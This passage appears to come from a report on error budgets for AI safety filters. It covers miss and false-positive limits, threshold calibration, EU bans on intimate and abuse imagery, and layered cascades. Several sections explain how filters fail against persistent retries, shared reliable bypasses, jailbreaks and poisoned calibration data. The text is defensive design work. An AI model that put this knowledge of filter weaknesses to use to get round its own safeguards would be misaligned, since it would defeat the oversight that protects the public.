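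A budget needs separate limits for false positives and misses, and the operator shouldn't be able to offset a breach of one with good results on the other. Agarwal and colleagues likewise want platforms to declare targets for both precision and recall.

A plain count of errors is too crude, because some errors do much more harm than others. A budget can account for this by weighting errors by severity. Google gives the example of an app that stores contacts. If profile pictures sometimes fail to load, engineers should fix the fault quickly, but if the app shows one user's private contacts to another, Google thinks it would be appropriate to take the whole service down.

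The weight given to a filter's miss can depend on how much the reply adds to what the user could find elsewhere. Google similarly compares a service's error rate with that of internet providers, whose failures affect between 0.01% and 1% of requests. Users will hardly notice the errors of a service that fails less often than that. Likewise, a miss that repeats what weaker models already provide does less harm than one that gives the user something new.

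Each limit also needs a named owner who answers for it. Product staff hear the complaints about false positives, and safety staff worry about misses, so one person in charge of both limits could favour one side. Someone else should do the measuring. Google uses its monitoring system as a neutral third party. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI makes a similar division for the most serious risks. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), providers must allocate four responsibilities: risk oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. The code does not prescribe error budgets for filters, but its separation of ownership from assurance suits them.

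The table gives a full budget for the invented filter. The category is practical help with biological weapons, and all the figures are invented.

| Error | Limit | Unit | Period | Severity weight | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False positive, weaker model answers | 4,500 | Exchanges | Day | 1 | Head of product |
| False positive, user gets no answer | 500 | Exchanges | Day | 5 | Head of product |
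| False positive, vetted biologists | 2% | Share of their acceptable exchanges | Month | Counted above | Head of research access |
| Miss, help easily found elsewhere | 440 | Exchanges | Quarter | 1 | Head of safeguards |
| Miss, help hard to find elsewhere | 10 | Exchanges | Quarter | 100 | Head of safeguards |

Biologists have a separate limit because the filter could meet the overall limit while wrongly blocking a large share of their exchanges. Suppose vetted biologists send 10,000 acceptable exchanges a day, 0.1% of all traffic, and the filter blocks 20% of them. Those 2,000 false positives could fit within the overall limit of 5,000, even though the biologists would struggle to use the service.

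The weights show when the mix of errors gets worse, even if the total falls. The limits on misses add up to 450 exchanges a quarter, or 1,440 weighted points (440 minor misses × 1 + 10 serious misses × 100). A quarter with 300 minor misses and 15 serious ones has 30% fewer misses than the limits allow, but it scores 1,800 points, which is 25% over the weighted total. The weights compare misses with each other and false positives with each other, but they don't set how many false positives are as bad as one miss.

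The periods differ because false positives are much more frequent than serious misses. Thousands of false positives occur every day, so a daily figure is fairly stable. Ten serious misses a quarter is about one every nine days, so checking them against a daily limit of zero or one would reveal very little.

### How large each limit should be

Google sizes an error budget by comparing the cost of the next improvement with its value. Suppose a service earns $1 million and its engineers could raise its reliability from 99.9% to 99.99%. The extra 0.09% of successful requests is worth $900, so the work is worthwhile only if it costs less than that.

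A filter's operator can make the same comparison in errors instead of money. In the earlier table of thresholds, lowering the threshold from 0.8 to 0.5 adds 300 false positives for each miss prevented, and lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 adds over 11,000. An operator who thinks one miss is as bad as 1,000 false positives would stop at 0.5, with a daily budget of about 5,000 false positives and 5 misses. One who thinks a miss is as bad as 20,000 false positives would choose 0.3 and accept about 50,000 false positives and one miss a day.

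Measurement can't determine that exchange rate, because it depends on how people value a stranger's safety against a user's convenience. The calculation is still useful because it shows what rate a choice implies. Someone who chooses 0.3 over 0.5 is treating a miss as at least 11,000 times as bad as a false positive, and colleagues can argue about whether that is right.

Different users may need different budgets. Some teams that use Google's storage system Bigtable need fast answers, and others need to process data in bulk. Making the whole system fast enough for everyone would cost too much, so Google can run separate clusters for the two groups. An AI developer can likewise give vetted researchers a looser filter, as Anthropic does through its access programmes. The developer can then set a stricter limit on false positives for those researchers without allowing more misses among anonymous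 users.

Google treats its reliability target as a maximum as well as a minimum, since unnecessary reliability wastes effort that could go into new features. A maximum works poorly for a filter's misses, because an operator with room left in its miss budget has no reason to let more through unless doing so reduces false positives.

The operator also has to allow for chance. If a filter produces ten serious misses a quarter on average, and they occur independently, it will exceed a limit of ten in about 42% of quarters without getting any worse. To keep such accidental breaches to about one quarter in twenty, its true average would have to be about six. Google handles a similar problem by setting a stricter target internally than the one it promises customers. Alvidrez's example is 99.95% against 99.9%. Agarwal and colleagues add that whoever declares a budget should specify whether it limits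 the errors that actually occur in a period or the long-run average, since a single bad quarter breaches the first kind of limit but may not breach the second.

An operator that fears embarrassment can also declare a budget so generous that it will never be exceeded, or redefine the traffic that the budget covers. Agarwal and colleagues propose that platforms publish the same target that their staff work towards, fix the definition of the traffic along with it, and give a reason for each revision. These rules would make a lax target easier to notice, but outsiders would still have to trust the company that its staff use the published target.

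### One user, many attempts

People who want withheld content can keep trying until the filter lets some through. An error budget borrowed from reliability engineering doesn't account for this, because it assumes that errors are accidents. That assumption is reasonable for most server failures, since hardly anyone wants them to happen.

The invented filter misses 5% of exchanges in the withheld category. If a user makes *n* attempts and each has an independent chance *m* of getting through, the chance of at least one miss is 1 − (1 − *m*)^*n*. At a 5% miss rate, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%, after 20 attempts and 99% after 90. A limit of 5% per exchange therefore gives little protection against someone who has time to make dozens of attempts.

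To hold a user's chance of success over 20 attempts to 5%, the filter could miss only about 0.26% of the exchanges it should withhold. For 1,000 attempts, it could miss only about 0.005%, which means recall of about 99.995%.

Real attempts are not independent, and this can make the true risk higher or lower. A user who resends the same words may be blocked every time, while a user who learns from each block can improve the next attempt. Two filters can also have the same 5% miss rate but very different weaknesses. Suppose one misses a random 5% of attempts, while the other blocks 95% of techniques every time and never blocks the remaining 5%. A persistent user will eventually get past the first filter. The second will stop anyone who sticks to a technique it blocks, but once somebody finds and shares one that works, everyone who uses it will get through.

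Alternatively, the operator could count by user and require that no more than 1% of people who seek withheld content obtain any within a month, however often they try. This limit is more closely tied to the harm, and the operator can meet it partly by detecting persistent attempts. Someone who makes 20 attempts against the invented filter will get about 19 blocks, while an ordinary user with 1,000 acceptable exchanges will get half a block on average. False positives cluster, though, so a virologist may also get 19 blocks in an afternoon, and a system that suspends accounts after repeated blocks would suspend such people first. Attackers can also spread their attempts over many accounts.

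An operator can also budget for effort by requiring that skilled testers need at least a certain number of hours to find a reliable bypass, a technique that gets withheld content through nearly every time. The invented budget could set this minimum at 1,000 hours. Anthropic provides this kind of evidence when it reports how long its bug bounty ran without producing a universal bypass, though the rate at which testers find gaps needs careful interpretation.

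Effort matters because a bypass can abruptly raise the number of misses. If someone finds a reliable one and uses it 40 times a day for ten days before the operator closes it, that makes 400 misses, while the invented filter would normally have about 50 in the same period. But the figure in hours depends on the testers' skill, and it stops applying once somebody publishes the technique, since the next user needs no effort. An effort limit therefore also needs a limit on how long a known bypass may stay open.

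None of these measures can replace the others. A rate per exchange is the easiest to estimate from a test set and shows whether a new version of the filter is worse than the last. Limits per user and per hour of effort are better guides to what a determined person can obtain.

### When one miss could be catastrophic

The invented budget allows ten serious misses a quarter in a category that concerns biological weapons. Many people would object that no such number is acceptable if a single miss could help kill thousands. Error budgets come from services whose failures are small, frequent and mostly repairable. A failed request can succeed a second later, and a good month makes up for a bad one, but no later performance can make up for an epidemic. A written allowance might also lead staff to treat nine serious misses as a good result.

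Defenders of budgets reply that a filter will miss some exchanges even if its operators refuse to state an acceptable number. The hypothetical filter misses one a day even at its strictest threshold. Whoever sets the threshold accepts some number of misses, and unless they write that number down, nobody can question it or notice when it grows.

Taken literally, the objection rules out much more than error budgets, because only withholding a whole subject, or the model itself, would bring the number of misses close to zero. Anthropic came close to withholding all of biology when it launched Fable 5, but only for two months. A developer that releases a capable model behind an imperfect filter has already rejected zero tolerance, whatever it promises in its policy documents.

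The reply has a weakness too, because the operator can't estimate the risk from the number of misses without knowing the chance that a serious miss leads to a catastrophe. Ten serious misses a quarter is 40 a year. If one in a million of them led to a catastrophe, the yearly risk would be about 1 in 25,000. If one in 10,000 did, it would be about 1 in 250. Nobody has good data on this chance, and experts could easily disagree by a factor of 100, so a limit of ten may look careful even though the risk is almost unknown.

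Stating the number still helps despite the uncertainty, because it can lead to the objector's own conclusion. Suppose the operator will tolerate a yearly risk of catastrophe of 1 in 25,000 but fears that one serious miss in 10,000 could be catastrophic. The operator can then accept only 0.4 serious misses a year, or one every two and a half years. If no available filter can achieve that, the operator has to remove the capability, restrict it to vetted users or delay the release. An operator who says only that misses are unacceptable has no threshold for deciding when a filter is too weak for the model.

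The objection is more persuasive about how staff should use the number. At Google, developers may deliberately take more risks while plenty of budget remains. Staff should not treat unused budget for serious misses as permission to take more risks, and they should investigate every serious miss they find, including the first. The limit should also be set before launch. Google notes that safety-critical systems typically have their risk tolerance built into the basic definition of the product, whereas its own teams negotiate theirs. A filter for biological weapons content should follow the safety-critical practice, because a product team under pressure to reduce complaints should not be able to renegotiate the limit each quarter.

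### Content that EU law prohibits

For some content, the law appears to have set the error budget at zero. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added two prohibitions to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, and they began to apply on 2 December 2026. One covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video, audio or similar material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activities, without their explicit consent. The other covers systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7% of worldwide annual turnover.

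The ban is conditional. A provider, the company that puts the system on the market, breaks the rule in two cases. Either it intends the system to produce such material, or the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that requires no significant technical modification, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to "reliably prevent" it and to correct misuse that people observe or report. A deployer, someone who uses the system, breaks the rule only by using it for the purpose of making such material. The law firm William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) states that a system's capability alone does not trigger the prohibition.

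The regulation's recitals, which guide its interpretation, treat safeguards as adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material in each specific case. Their examples include output controls and content filters. "Sufficiently reduce" allows for some misses, and the recitals exclude accidental generation from the prohibition on use. So not every miss is an infringement by the provider, but the regulation sets no permitted number of misses. Other laws, including criminal law, may still apply to the same conduct.

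An operator therefore shouldn't budget an allowance for this material as though the law permitted one. It still needs to measure its misses, because "demonstrably" requires evidence. Its budget for this material could set a recall target for disguised requests and a deadline for correcting any discovered miss, without giving staff a quota of misses to use up.

The word "reproducible" makes the number of attempts relevant. A single freak result may not count as reproducible, but a technique that works every time probably does. A filter that misses a random 5% of attempts falls between the two, since most users who tried 20 times would succeed at least once, and it is unclear whether a court would call that reproducible. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on the bans and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

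False positives need a limit here as well. The ban on intimate material does not cover cartoonish depictions, images of people who cannot be identified, or material the person depicted has agreed to. A filter that blocks all nudity would withhold lawful art and medical images. A filter also can't determine from a picture whether the person consented, so the recitals call for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent in systems intended to make intimate material.

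Testing a filter for child sexual abuse material is also difficult because a test that gets past the filter may produce illegal material. The regulation allows legitimate compliance testing only where national law provides a "without right" defence, which exempts certain authorised activities. A provider that wants to measure how often its filter misses this material therefore has to find out what each country allows before testing begins.

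## How is a blocking threshold set, and what can be guaranteed?

An error budget limits how many errors a filter may make, and an operator meets it by adjusting the filter's threshold. The operator can weigh the harm of wrongly blocking content against the harm of wrongly allowing it, and block whenever blocking is expected to do less harm. Alternatively, the operator can cap one kind of error and reduce the other as far as the classifier allows. A cap can come with a mathematical guarantee, though a narrower one than an operator might hope for.

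### Weighing the costs of the two errors

Suppose an exchange has probability *p* of belonging to the withheld category. Blocking it is a mistake with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost of blocking is (1 − *p*) × c_FP, where c_FP is the cost of a false positive. The expected cost of letting it through is *p* × c_FN, where c_FN is the cost of a miss. Blocking is cheaper when (1 − *p*) × c_FP is less than *p* × c_FN, which rearranges to

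*p* > c_FP / (c_FP + c_FN).

*Misclassification cost-sensitive ensemble learning* (2020) credits the computer scientist Charles Elkan with a rule that sets the threshold by how bad each kind of error is. If a miss and a false positive are equally bad, the filter should block anything more likely than not to be a violation. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false positive, the threshold is 1 / 10,001, or about 0.01%, so the filter should block an exchange even if it is 99.98% likely to be acceptable.

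The threshold can vary with the user, because a false positive does more harm to some users than to others. In the invented budget, a false positive counted five times as much when the user got no answer as when a weaker model answered. If a miss counts 10,000 times as much as the milder false positive, the threshold is about 0.01% for users with a fallback model and 5 / 10,005, or about 0.05%, for users without one.

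### Scores that are not probabilities

The rule needs calibrated probabilities. A filter is calibrated if, among the exchanges it gives a 1% probability of belonging to the withheld category, about 1% do belong to it, and likewise for every other probability. As *To do or not to do* (2021) notes, scores that only rank cases are not enough.

The counts in the invented table of thresholds imply that an exchange scoring between 0.3 and 0.5 has about a 0.009% probability of being a violation, just under the 0.01% probability threshold, while one scoring between 0.5 and 0.8 has about a 0.33% probability. An operator with these costs would therefore set the score threshold near 0.5. An operator who mistook the scores for probabilities would set it at 0.0001 and block far more traffic than the costs justify.

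Scores often overstate the risk because violations are much more common in training data than in real traffic. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, explains how to adjust a threshold for both this difference and how bad each kind of error is. Suppose a classifier's scores are accurate probabilities for training data that are half violations. A score of 0.91 then means odds of about 10 to 1 in favour of a violation. In traffic with 100,000 acceptable exchanges for each violation, the same evidence gives odds of about 1 to 10,000. The right threshold is therefore about 0.91 if missing a violation is 10,000 times as bad as withholding an acceptable exchange.

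According to *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025), a classifier used at a single threshold needs to be calibrated only at that point. But to check a probability of 0.01%, staff would have to label about 100,000 exchanges with scores near the threshold to find ten violations. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) cites an argument that a low average calibration error doesn't limit risk, because the average doesn't show where in the score range the errors fall. It also cites research in which the calibration of safety classifiers worsened under jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards.

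Some filters output only a label. *ProbGuard* (2026) cites Llama Guard 3 and ShieldGemma as examples. Its own method instead estimates risk from the probabilities that the main model assigns to its possible continuations. These estimates were better calibrated than those of rival methods on nearly all the test sets.

### Capping one error

People may never agree that a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false positive. Even if they do, the cost rule puts no explicit limit on either error rate, as *Imbalanced classification* (2020) points out. Neyman-Pearson classification limits one of them. The designer caps the rate of the more important error, then picks the threshold that makes the other as rare as possible within that cap. If false positives are capped at 0.05%, the designer picks the lowest threshold that keeps them at or below that rate.

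The Neyman-Pearson method requires no estimate of how serious each type of error is or how common each class is. *Intentional Control of Type I Error over Unconscious Data Distortion* (2018) gives an example with a 5% cap on the more serious error. When one class becomes twice as common as the other, the threshold that minimises total errors shifts, and the rate of the more serious error reaches 25.7%. The Neyman-Pearson threshold does not change, so its rate for that error stays at 5%.

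In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) cap whichever error has the worse consequences, which in cancer diagnosis is telling a patient with cancer that they are healthy. By the same reasoning, a designer should cap misses for content such as help with biological weapons and accept the resulting false positives. A cap on false positives suits categories where one miss does limited harm and over-blocking would spoil the service for many people.

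A cap on misses is harder to support, because it requires examples of the withheld category that resemble the cases the filter will process. The invented service has nearly ten million acceptable exchanges a day but only 100 violations, and nobody knows in advance which ones they are. Tong and colleagues had a similar problem with a forecasting data set in which only 60 of 6,365 observations preceded a state-led mass killing. They suggested that forecasters who wanted a false alarm rate of at most 40% might have to accept a 20% cap on missed killings, and even that cap held with only 90% confidence.

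If an error budget limits both false positives and false negatives, there may be no threshold that meets it. The operator then needs a better classifier, or a second threshold that sends doubtful cases to a filter that uses more compute.

An operator also cannot enforce an error cap by finding a threshold that meets it on a test set. In a simulation, Tong and colleagues drew 1,000 data sets of 1,000 points each and chose the lowest threshold that kept the measured error at or below 5%. The true error was above 5% about half the time. Cross-validation, which repeatedly splits the data to test a choice on held-out points, did no better.

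### Calibrating on acceptable exchanges

Conformal calibration corrects for this. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a version for detecting outliers, which works for a filter as follows:

1. Finish training the filter and make no further changes to it.
2. Collect *n* acceptable exchanges at random from the traffic that the filter will screen, leaving out any used in training.
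3. Score them and sort the scores from lowest to highest.
4. Take the score in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the permitted false positive rate. Block every later exchange that scores higher.

The method works because a new acceptable exchange from the same traffic is equally likely to take any of the *n* + 1 places in the ranking, so its chance of landing above the threshold is at most α. This bound holds even if the classifier is poor. A filter that scored exchanges at random would meet it but miss almost every violation.

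A 0.05% bound allows one chance in 2,000. A new example takes the top place in the ranking with probability 1 / (*n* + 1), so *n* must be at least 1,999. With exactly 1,999 examples, the threshold is the highest score, and with 19,999 it is the tenth-highest. With only 1,000 examples, the formula selects the 1,001st-lowest score, which doesn't exist, so the filter could keep the guarantee only by blocking nothing.

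Labelling these examples takes little work when violations are rare. A random sample of 1,999 exchanges from the invented service has only about a 2% chance of including a violation. Staff need to check only the exchanges with the highest scores, because those scores determine the threshold. If they leave a violation among those exchanges, the threshold rises and the filter misses more violations. *Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (2021) shows that mislabelled examples can make a threshold too conservative in this way and offers a correction.

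The sample must also include exchanges that the current filter blocked. The exchanges it let through all score below the current threshold, so calibrating the same classifier on them alone would produce a lower threshold. Repeating this would lower the threshold further and block more acceptable exchanges each time.

### An average guarantee and a guarantee for one filter

The bound α applies to the error rate averaged over all the calibration samples that an operator might have drawn. The operator draws only one sample and uses the resulting threshold for every exchange, so an unlucky sample keeps the error rate above α until someone recalibrates.

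*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) gives the exact distribution of the actual false positive rate. With 1,999 examples and a target of 0.05%, the chance that the actual rate exceeds the target is 0.9995^1999, or about 37%, and the chance that it exceeds 0.1% is about 14%. At a rate above 0.1%, the invented service would wrongly block more than 10,000 exchanges a day, even though its engineers had followed the procedure correctly.

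Tong and colleagues offer a stronger guarantee, that the true rate stays under the cap with a chosen probability. This takes at least log δ / log(1 − α) examples, where α is the cap and δ is the accepted chance of failure. With a 5% chance of failure, the minimum is 59 examples for a 5% cap and 5,990 for a 0.05% cap.

| Calibration examples | Threshold | Average false positive rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 0.05% |
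|---|---|---|---|
| 1,999 | Highest score | 0.050% | 37% |
| 5,990 | Highest score | 0.017% | 5% |
| 100,000 | 39th-highest score | 0.039% | 5% |

With 5,990 examples, the filter uses on average only a third of its false positive budget, so it misses content it could have blocked within that budget. More examples would prevent most of these extra misses. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest that about 1,000 examples are enough for most purposes, but their illustration uses a 10% error rate. Bates and colleagues show that the relative spread of the error rate depends on *n* × α, the number of examples times the target error rate, so an operator would need about 200,000 examples to get the same relative precision at 0.05%.

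Both guarantees cover acceptable traffic as a whole, so neither necessarily holds for a particular group such as biologists. Angelopoulos and Bates address this by calibrating the threshold separately for each group. To get the average guarantee at the invented budget's 2% limit for vetted biologists, calibration needs at least 49 acceptable exchanges from them. The biologists' threshold would probably be higher than everyone else's, so the filter would also miss more violations from that group.

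The same procedure can bound misses if the operator calibrates on withheld exchanges. To keep the miss rate to 5%, the operator needs at least 19 examples for the average guarantee and 59 for 95% confidence. Conformal risk control extends the average guarantee to errors of unequal severity, as long as the loss has a maximum and never rises when the filter becomes stricter. Suppose a serious miss counts for 100 points and the operator wants an average loss of at most one point per withheld exchange. By the formula in Angelopoulos and Bates, the operator then needs at least 99 examples, and with exactly 99 the filter must catch them all.

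### A test on email

*ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) tested conformal calibration on email screening, not on filtering an AI model's output. About 71% of the unwanted emails were ordinary spam rather than phishing. The study is still useful here because it compares language models as classifiers under a strict limit on false positives.

ConformalGuard leaves the classifier unchanged and compares each new email's score with the scores of 2,000 legitimate emails. It counts how many of those are at least as high, adds one, and divides by 2,001. The result is a p-value, which measures how unusual the score would be for a legitimate email, not the probability of phishing. Emails with a p-value above 0.10 pass. Those between 0.01 and 0.10 go to an analyst, and those between 0.005 and 0.01 go to a specialist. The system automatically blocks the rest, though staff can reverse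 this. If the guarantee holds, on average no more than 1% of legitimate emails reach the specialist or get blocked.

In a simulated inbox where 2% of emails were unwanted, the method produced 58 false positives per 10,000 emails using BERT, a small language model trained for the task. A threshold chosen in the usual way on validation data produced 83. The method therefore led to 25 fewer reviews (95% confidence interval 10 to 43), with almost no change in recall. The usual threshold had already met the 1% target, with a false positive rate of 0.8%. The reduction came from a stricter threshold, which an operator could have set by hand. The method's advantage is that it gives a reason to choose that threshold before any labelled results from live use arrive.

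The general-purpose models did worse. When asked for a probability of phishing, Claude Sonnet 4 returned only 11 distinct values and GPT-4o only 10. All emails with the same value fall on the same side of any threshold, so a small change in the target can move a large block of emails across the threshold or none. Standard recalibration doesn't help, because it changes the values without separating tied emails.

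| Classifier, 1% target | False positive rate, usual threshold | Recall, usual threshold | False positive rate, conformal | Recall, conformal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

Bista and colleagues would reject GPT-4o for this use because of its low recall. Averaging three varied runs of the model gave 105 distinct values and raised recall to 73.2% with a false positive rate of 0.5%, but required three model calls per email.

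At a target of 0.1%, which is still twice the invented filter's rate, Claude caught only 4% of the unwanted emails, while BERT caught 96.8%. An operator who builds a filter by asking a general model for a score may therefore find no threshold that is both strict enough and useful.

### Risk control for language-model filters

Some recent work filters false claims, rather than harmful content, from language-model output. *IntroConformal* (2026) removes doubtful claims from the answers of models that interpret images, and guarantees with high probability that, on average, at least 83% of the remaining claims are factual. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) argues that removing claims from a finished answer often leaves it incomplete or unhelpful. A harm filter that removed sentences instead of blocking whole replies could have the same problem.

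*Conformal Arbitrage* (2025), which is closer to harm filtering, uses conformal risk control to bound the average of a guardrail measure, such as the rate of safety violations, without access to the model's internals. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) calibrates separately on several sources of prompts and tests whether new prompts still match any of them. A mismatch can warn an operator that the calibration no longer applies.

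*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how thresholds for language-model safeguards hold up. The study tested five detectors on four small chat models. Four of the detectors look for jailbreaks in a model's internal activity, and the fifth measures how improbable the text is. All five judge prompts rather than replies. The study set thresholds at a percentile of the scores, without the conformal correction, but these thresholds depend on the same assumption about traffic as conformal ones.

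### What breaks the guarantee

That assumption is exchangeability, which means that if someone shuffled the calibration exchanges together with new acceptable ones, every order would be equally likely. Real services violate it in several ways.

Curated prompts are a poor calibration set for a public chatbot. Tehabsim and colleagues set thresholds for a 5% false positive rate on 200 prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions. On ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, a detector called MTK then wrongly flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of harmless prompts, depending on the chat model. With only 200 calibration prompts, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%. Setting the thresholds on other ToxicChat prompts brought MTK's rate back to between 3.2% and 5.4%.

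Small changes in traffic matter most when the target is very strict. Bista and colleagues bound the false positive rate at α + ε, where α is the target and ε is the total variation distance between the old and new acceptable traffic, roughly the share of traffic that has changed. If 1% changes, a filter calibrated to 0.05% could in the worst case have a false positive rate of 1.05%, which is 21 times its target. A new school term or a disease outbreak could plausibly change that much of a biology filter's traffic.

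Statisticians can correct for some changes in traffic by giving more weight to calibration examples that resemble the new traffic. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tried this on four safety classifiers. For three of them, the program that estimated the weights separated old traffic from new so completely that every weight fell to its minimum. The correction then had no effect and produced no warning. Simplifying the data first helped with one kind of change, but Leong did not test it on the others.

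Leong also built a monitor that compares recent scores with a fixed reference sample. It detected 86.8% of the changes, but most of those were switches from harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. Changes in the invented service's traffic would rarely be so obvious. Even if attacks rose a hundredfold, only about one in ten windows of 100 exchanges would contain a violation. The monitor's false alarms rose 5.4-fold on mixed traffic until Leong recalibrated it.

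The share of replies an output filter blocks depends on the model that writes them as well as on the filter's classifier. A new model may write longer or more technical answers, and the old threshold may then block a different share of them. Bista and colleagues recommend collecting new legitimate examples, rescoring them and recalibrating after any change to the classifier or its prompt.

Small changes to a filter can also have large effects. MTK compares each prompt with a bank of 1,600 reference prompts. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of them with examples of one type of attack and recalibrated the filter. With the chat model Llama-3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, while average detection of the other 11 types fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. With Mistral, detection fell even for the targeted attack, and the average for the other types fell from 47.2% to 9.5%. An operator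 who patches a filter against one reported bypass therefore has to retest it on everything else.

A policy revision changes which exchanges count as acceptable, as when Anthropic began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code. A calibration set labelled under the old rules would contain none of the newly permitted exchanges, so its bound would not cover them, and a classifier trained on the old rules would probably still give them high scores. When a policy becomes stricter, the old calibration set contains exchanges that the filter should now block. Their high scores keep the threshold too high, so the filter misses more of the content it should block.

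Attackers who change their methods can invalidate a bound on misses, but they don't affect a bound on false positives, which concerns only acceptable exchanges. *Confidently Wrong* cites studies in which the miss rates of deployed filters rose over months as attacks evolved. Attackers might also poison the calibration data by sending many harmless requests that look suspicious, which would raise the threshold. An ordinary user who is wrongly blocked may rephrase the request five times, and those exchanges are not independent examples.

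A filter can also meet its limit on false positives and still miss almost all prompts from a known attack. After recalibration on real users' prompts, MTK wrongly flagged 3.2% of harmless prompts on Llama-3, within the 5% limit, but it detected only 0.2% of the prompts from one published family of attacks, which was not designed to evade it.

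## How do the errors of several software layers combine?

An operator whose filter misses too much can add another layer of software. The whole system's error rate then depends on the rule that combines the layers' decisions and on whether the layers err on the same exchanges.

### Blocking on any flag, or only on confirmation

One rule is to block an exchange if any layer flags it. This makes misses rarer, because a violation has to get past every layer, but false positives accumulate. Suppose five layers each wrongly flag 1% of acceptable exchanges, independently. All five pass an acceptable exchange with probability 0.99^5, or 95.1%, so the service wrongly blocks 4.9% of them. On the invented service, that is about 490,000 exchanges a day. Keeping the total at 0.05% would require each layer to wrongly flag no more than about 0.01%.

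A filter on the request, the model's trained refusals and a filter on the reply can each end an exchange, even if nobody decided that one layer should be enough to block it. If a different team runs each layer, every team can report a low rate of wrongful blocks while users experience roughly the sum of those rates.

The other rule is to block an exchange only if a second layer confirms the first layer's flag. In this arrangement, which engineers call a cascade, a filter that needs little computation screens everything and passes suspicious exchanges to one that needs more. A violation gets through if either stage fails to flag it, so the second stage adds misses, but a harmless exchange is blocked only if both stages wrongly flag it.

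The filter in the invented example could be such a cascade. Its first stage has 98% recall and a 5% false positive rate. Its second stage judges only the exchanges that the first escalates, and has 97% recall and a 1% false positive rate on them. The combined recall is 0.98 × 0.97, or about 95%, and the combined false positive rate is 0.05 × 0.01, or 0.05%.

| Invented traffic | Exchanges a day | First stage escalates | Second stage blocks |
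|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld category | 100 | 98 | 95 |
| Acceptable | 9,999,900 | about 500,000 | about 5,000 |

The first stage alone would wrongly block half a million exchanges a day. It is useful as a screen because about one in 5,100 of the exchanges it escalates is a violation, compared with one in 100,000 in the full traffic.

The cascade also costs less than running the second stage on every exchange. If the first stage costs *c*₁ per exchange, the second costs *c*₂, and the first escalates a share *e* of exchanges, the average cost per exchange is *c*₁ + *e* × *c*₂. If the second stage costs 100 times as much as the first, and the first escalates 5% of exchanges, the cascade costs 6*c*₁ per exchange instead of 100*c*₁. The cascade saves money only if *e* is below 1 − *c*₁/*c*₂.

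### Dividing the miss budget

The invented filter misses 5 exchanges a day. In the cascade above, the first stage misses 2 of these and the second about 3. The next table shows other ways to divide the same total between the stages. The table's recall and escalation figures for the first stage are invented, and the rest follow from them.

| First-stage recall | Traffic escalated | First-stage misses a day | Second-stage recall needed | Second-stage misses a day | Second-stage false positive rate allowed |
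|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95.5% | 2% | 4.5 | 99.5% | 0.5 | 2.5% |
| 98% | 5% | 2 | 96.9% | 3 | 1% |
| 99.5% | 15% | 0.5 | 95.5% | 4.5 | 0.33% |

Lowering either stage's threshold prevents misses, but lowering the first uses more computing and lowering the second blocks more acceptable exchanges. Raising first-stage recall from 98% to 99.5% sends another million exchanges a day to the second stage, including 1.5 more violations. That is about 670,000 extra checks per additional violation, which would cost $67 at a hypothetical $0.0001 a check. In the earlier table of thresholds, catching one more violation meant at least 300 extra false positives. An operator who would rather spend $67 than wrongly block 300 exchanges should lower the first threshold and leave most of the miss budget to the second stage.

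With a loose first stage, the second stage can wrongly block only 0.33% of what it receives, as the last column of the table shows. This limit should be easier to meet than it looks, because the exchanges that a lower threshold adds are less suspicious and the second stage should clear most of them easily.

Another reason to leave the first stage only a small share of the budget is that no later layer examines the exchanges it passes, so its misses never appear in the list of escalated cases. When the second stage misses something, the log at least records that the first stage flagged the exchange. Each stage therefore needs its own limit. Over a 90-day quarter, the 450 misses in the invented budget would divide into about 180 for the first stage and 270 for the second.

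### When layers make the same mistakes

Multiplying error rates assumes that the layers err independently. That is often wrong, because if one classifier wrongly flags a vaccine question as dangerous, another is likely to do the same, especially if both were trained on the same examples. The following table compares independent errors with complete overlap, in which the layer with more errors also makes every error that the other layer makes. The two invented layers have false positive rates of 5% and 1% and miss rates of 2% and 3%, all measured on the full traffic.

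| Rule | Error | Independent | Complete overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second layer must confirm | False positives | 0.05% | 1% |
| Second layer must confirm | Misses | 4.9% | 3% |
| Any layer may block | False positives | 5.95% | 5% |
| Any layer may block | Misses | 0.06% | 2% |

In the cascade, complete overlap between the layers' errors raises false positives twentyfold, from about 5,000 to 100,000 a day on the invented service, and slightly reduces misses. If any layer may block, the same overlap raises misses more than thirtyfold and slightly reduces false positives. In both arrangements, overlap removes most of the benefit expected from the extra layer.

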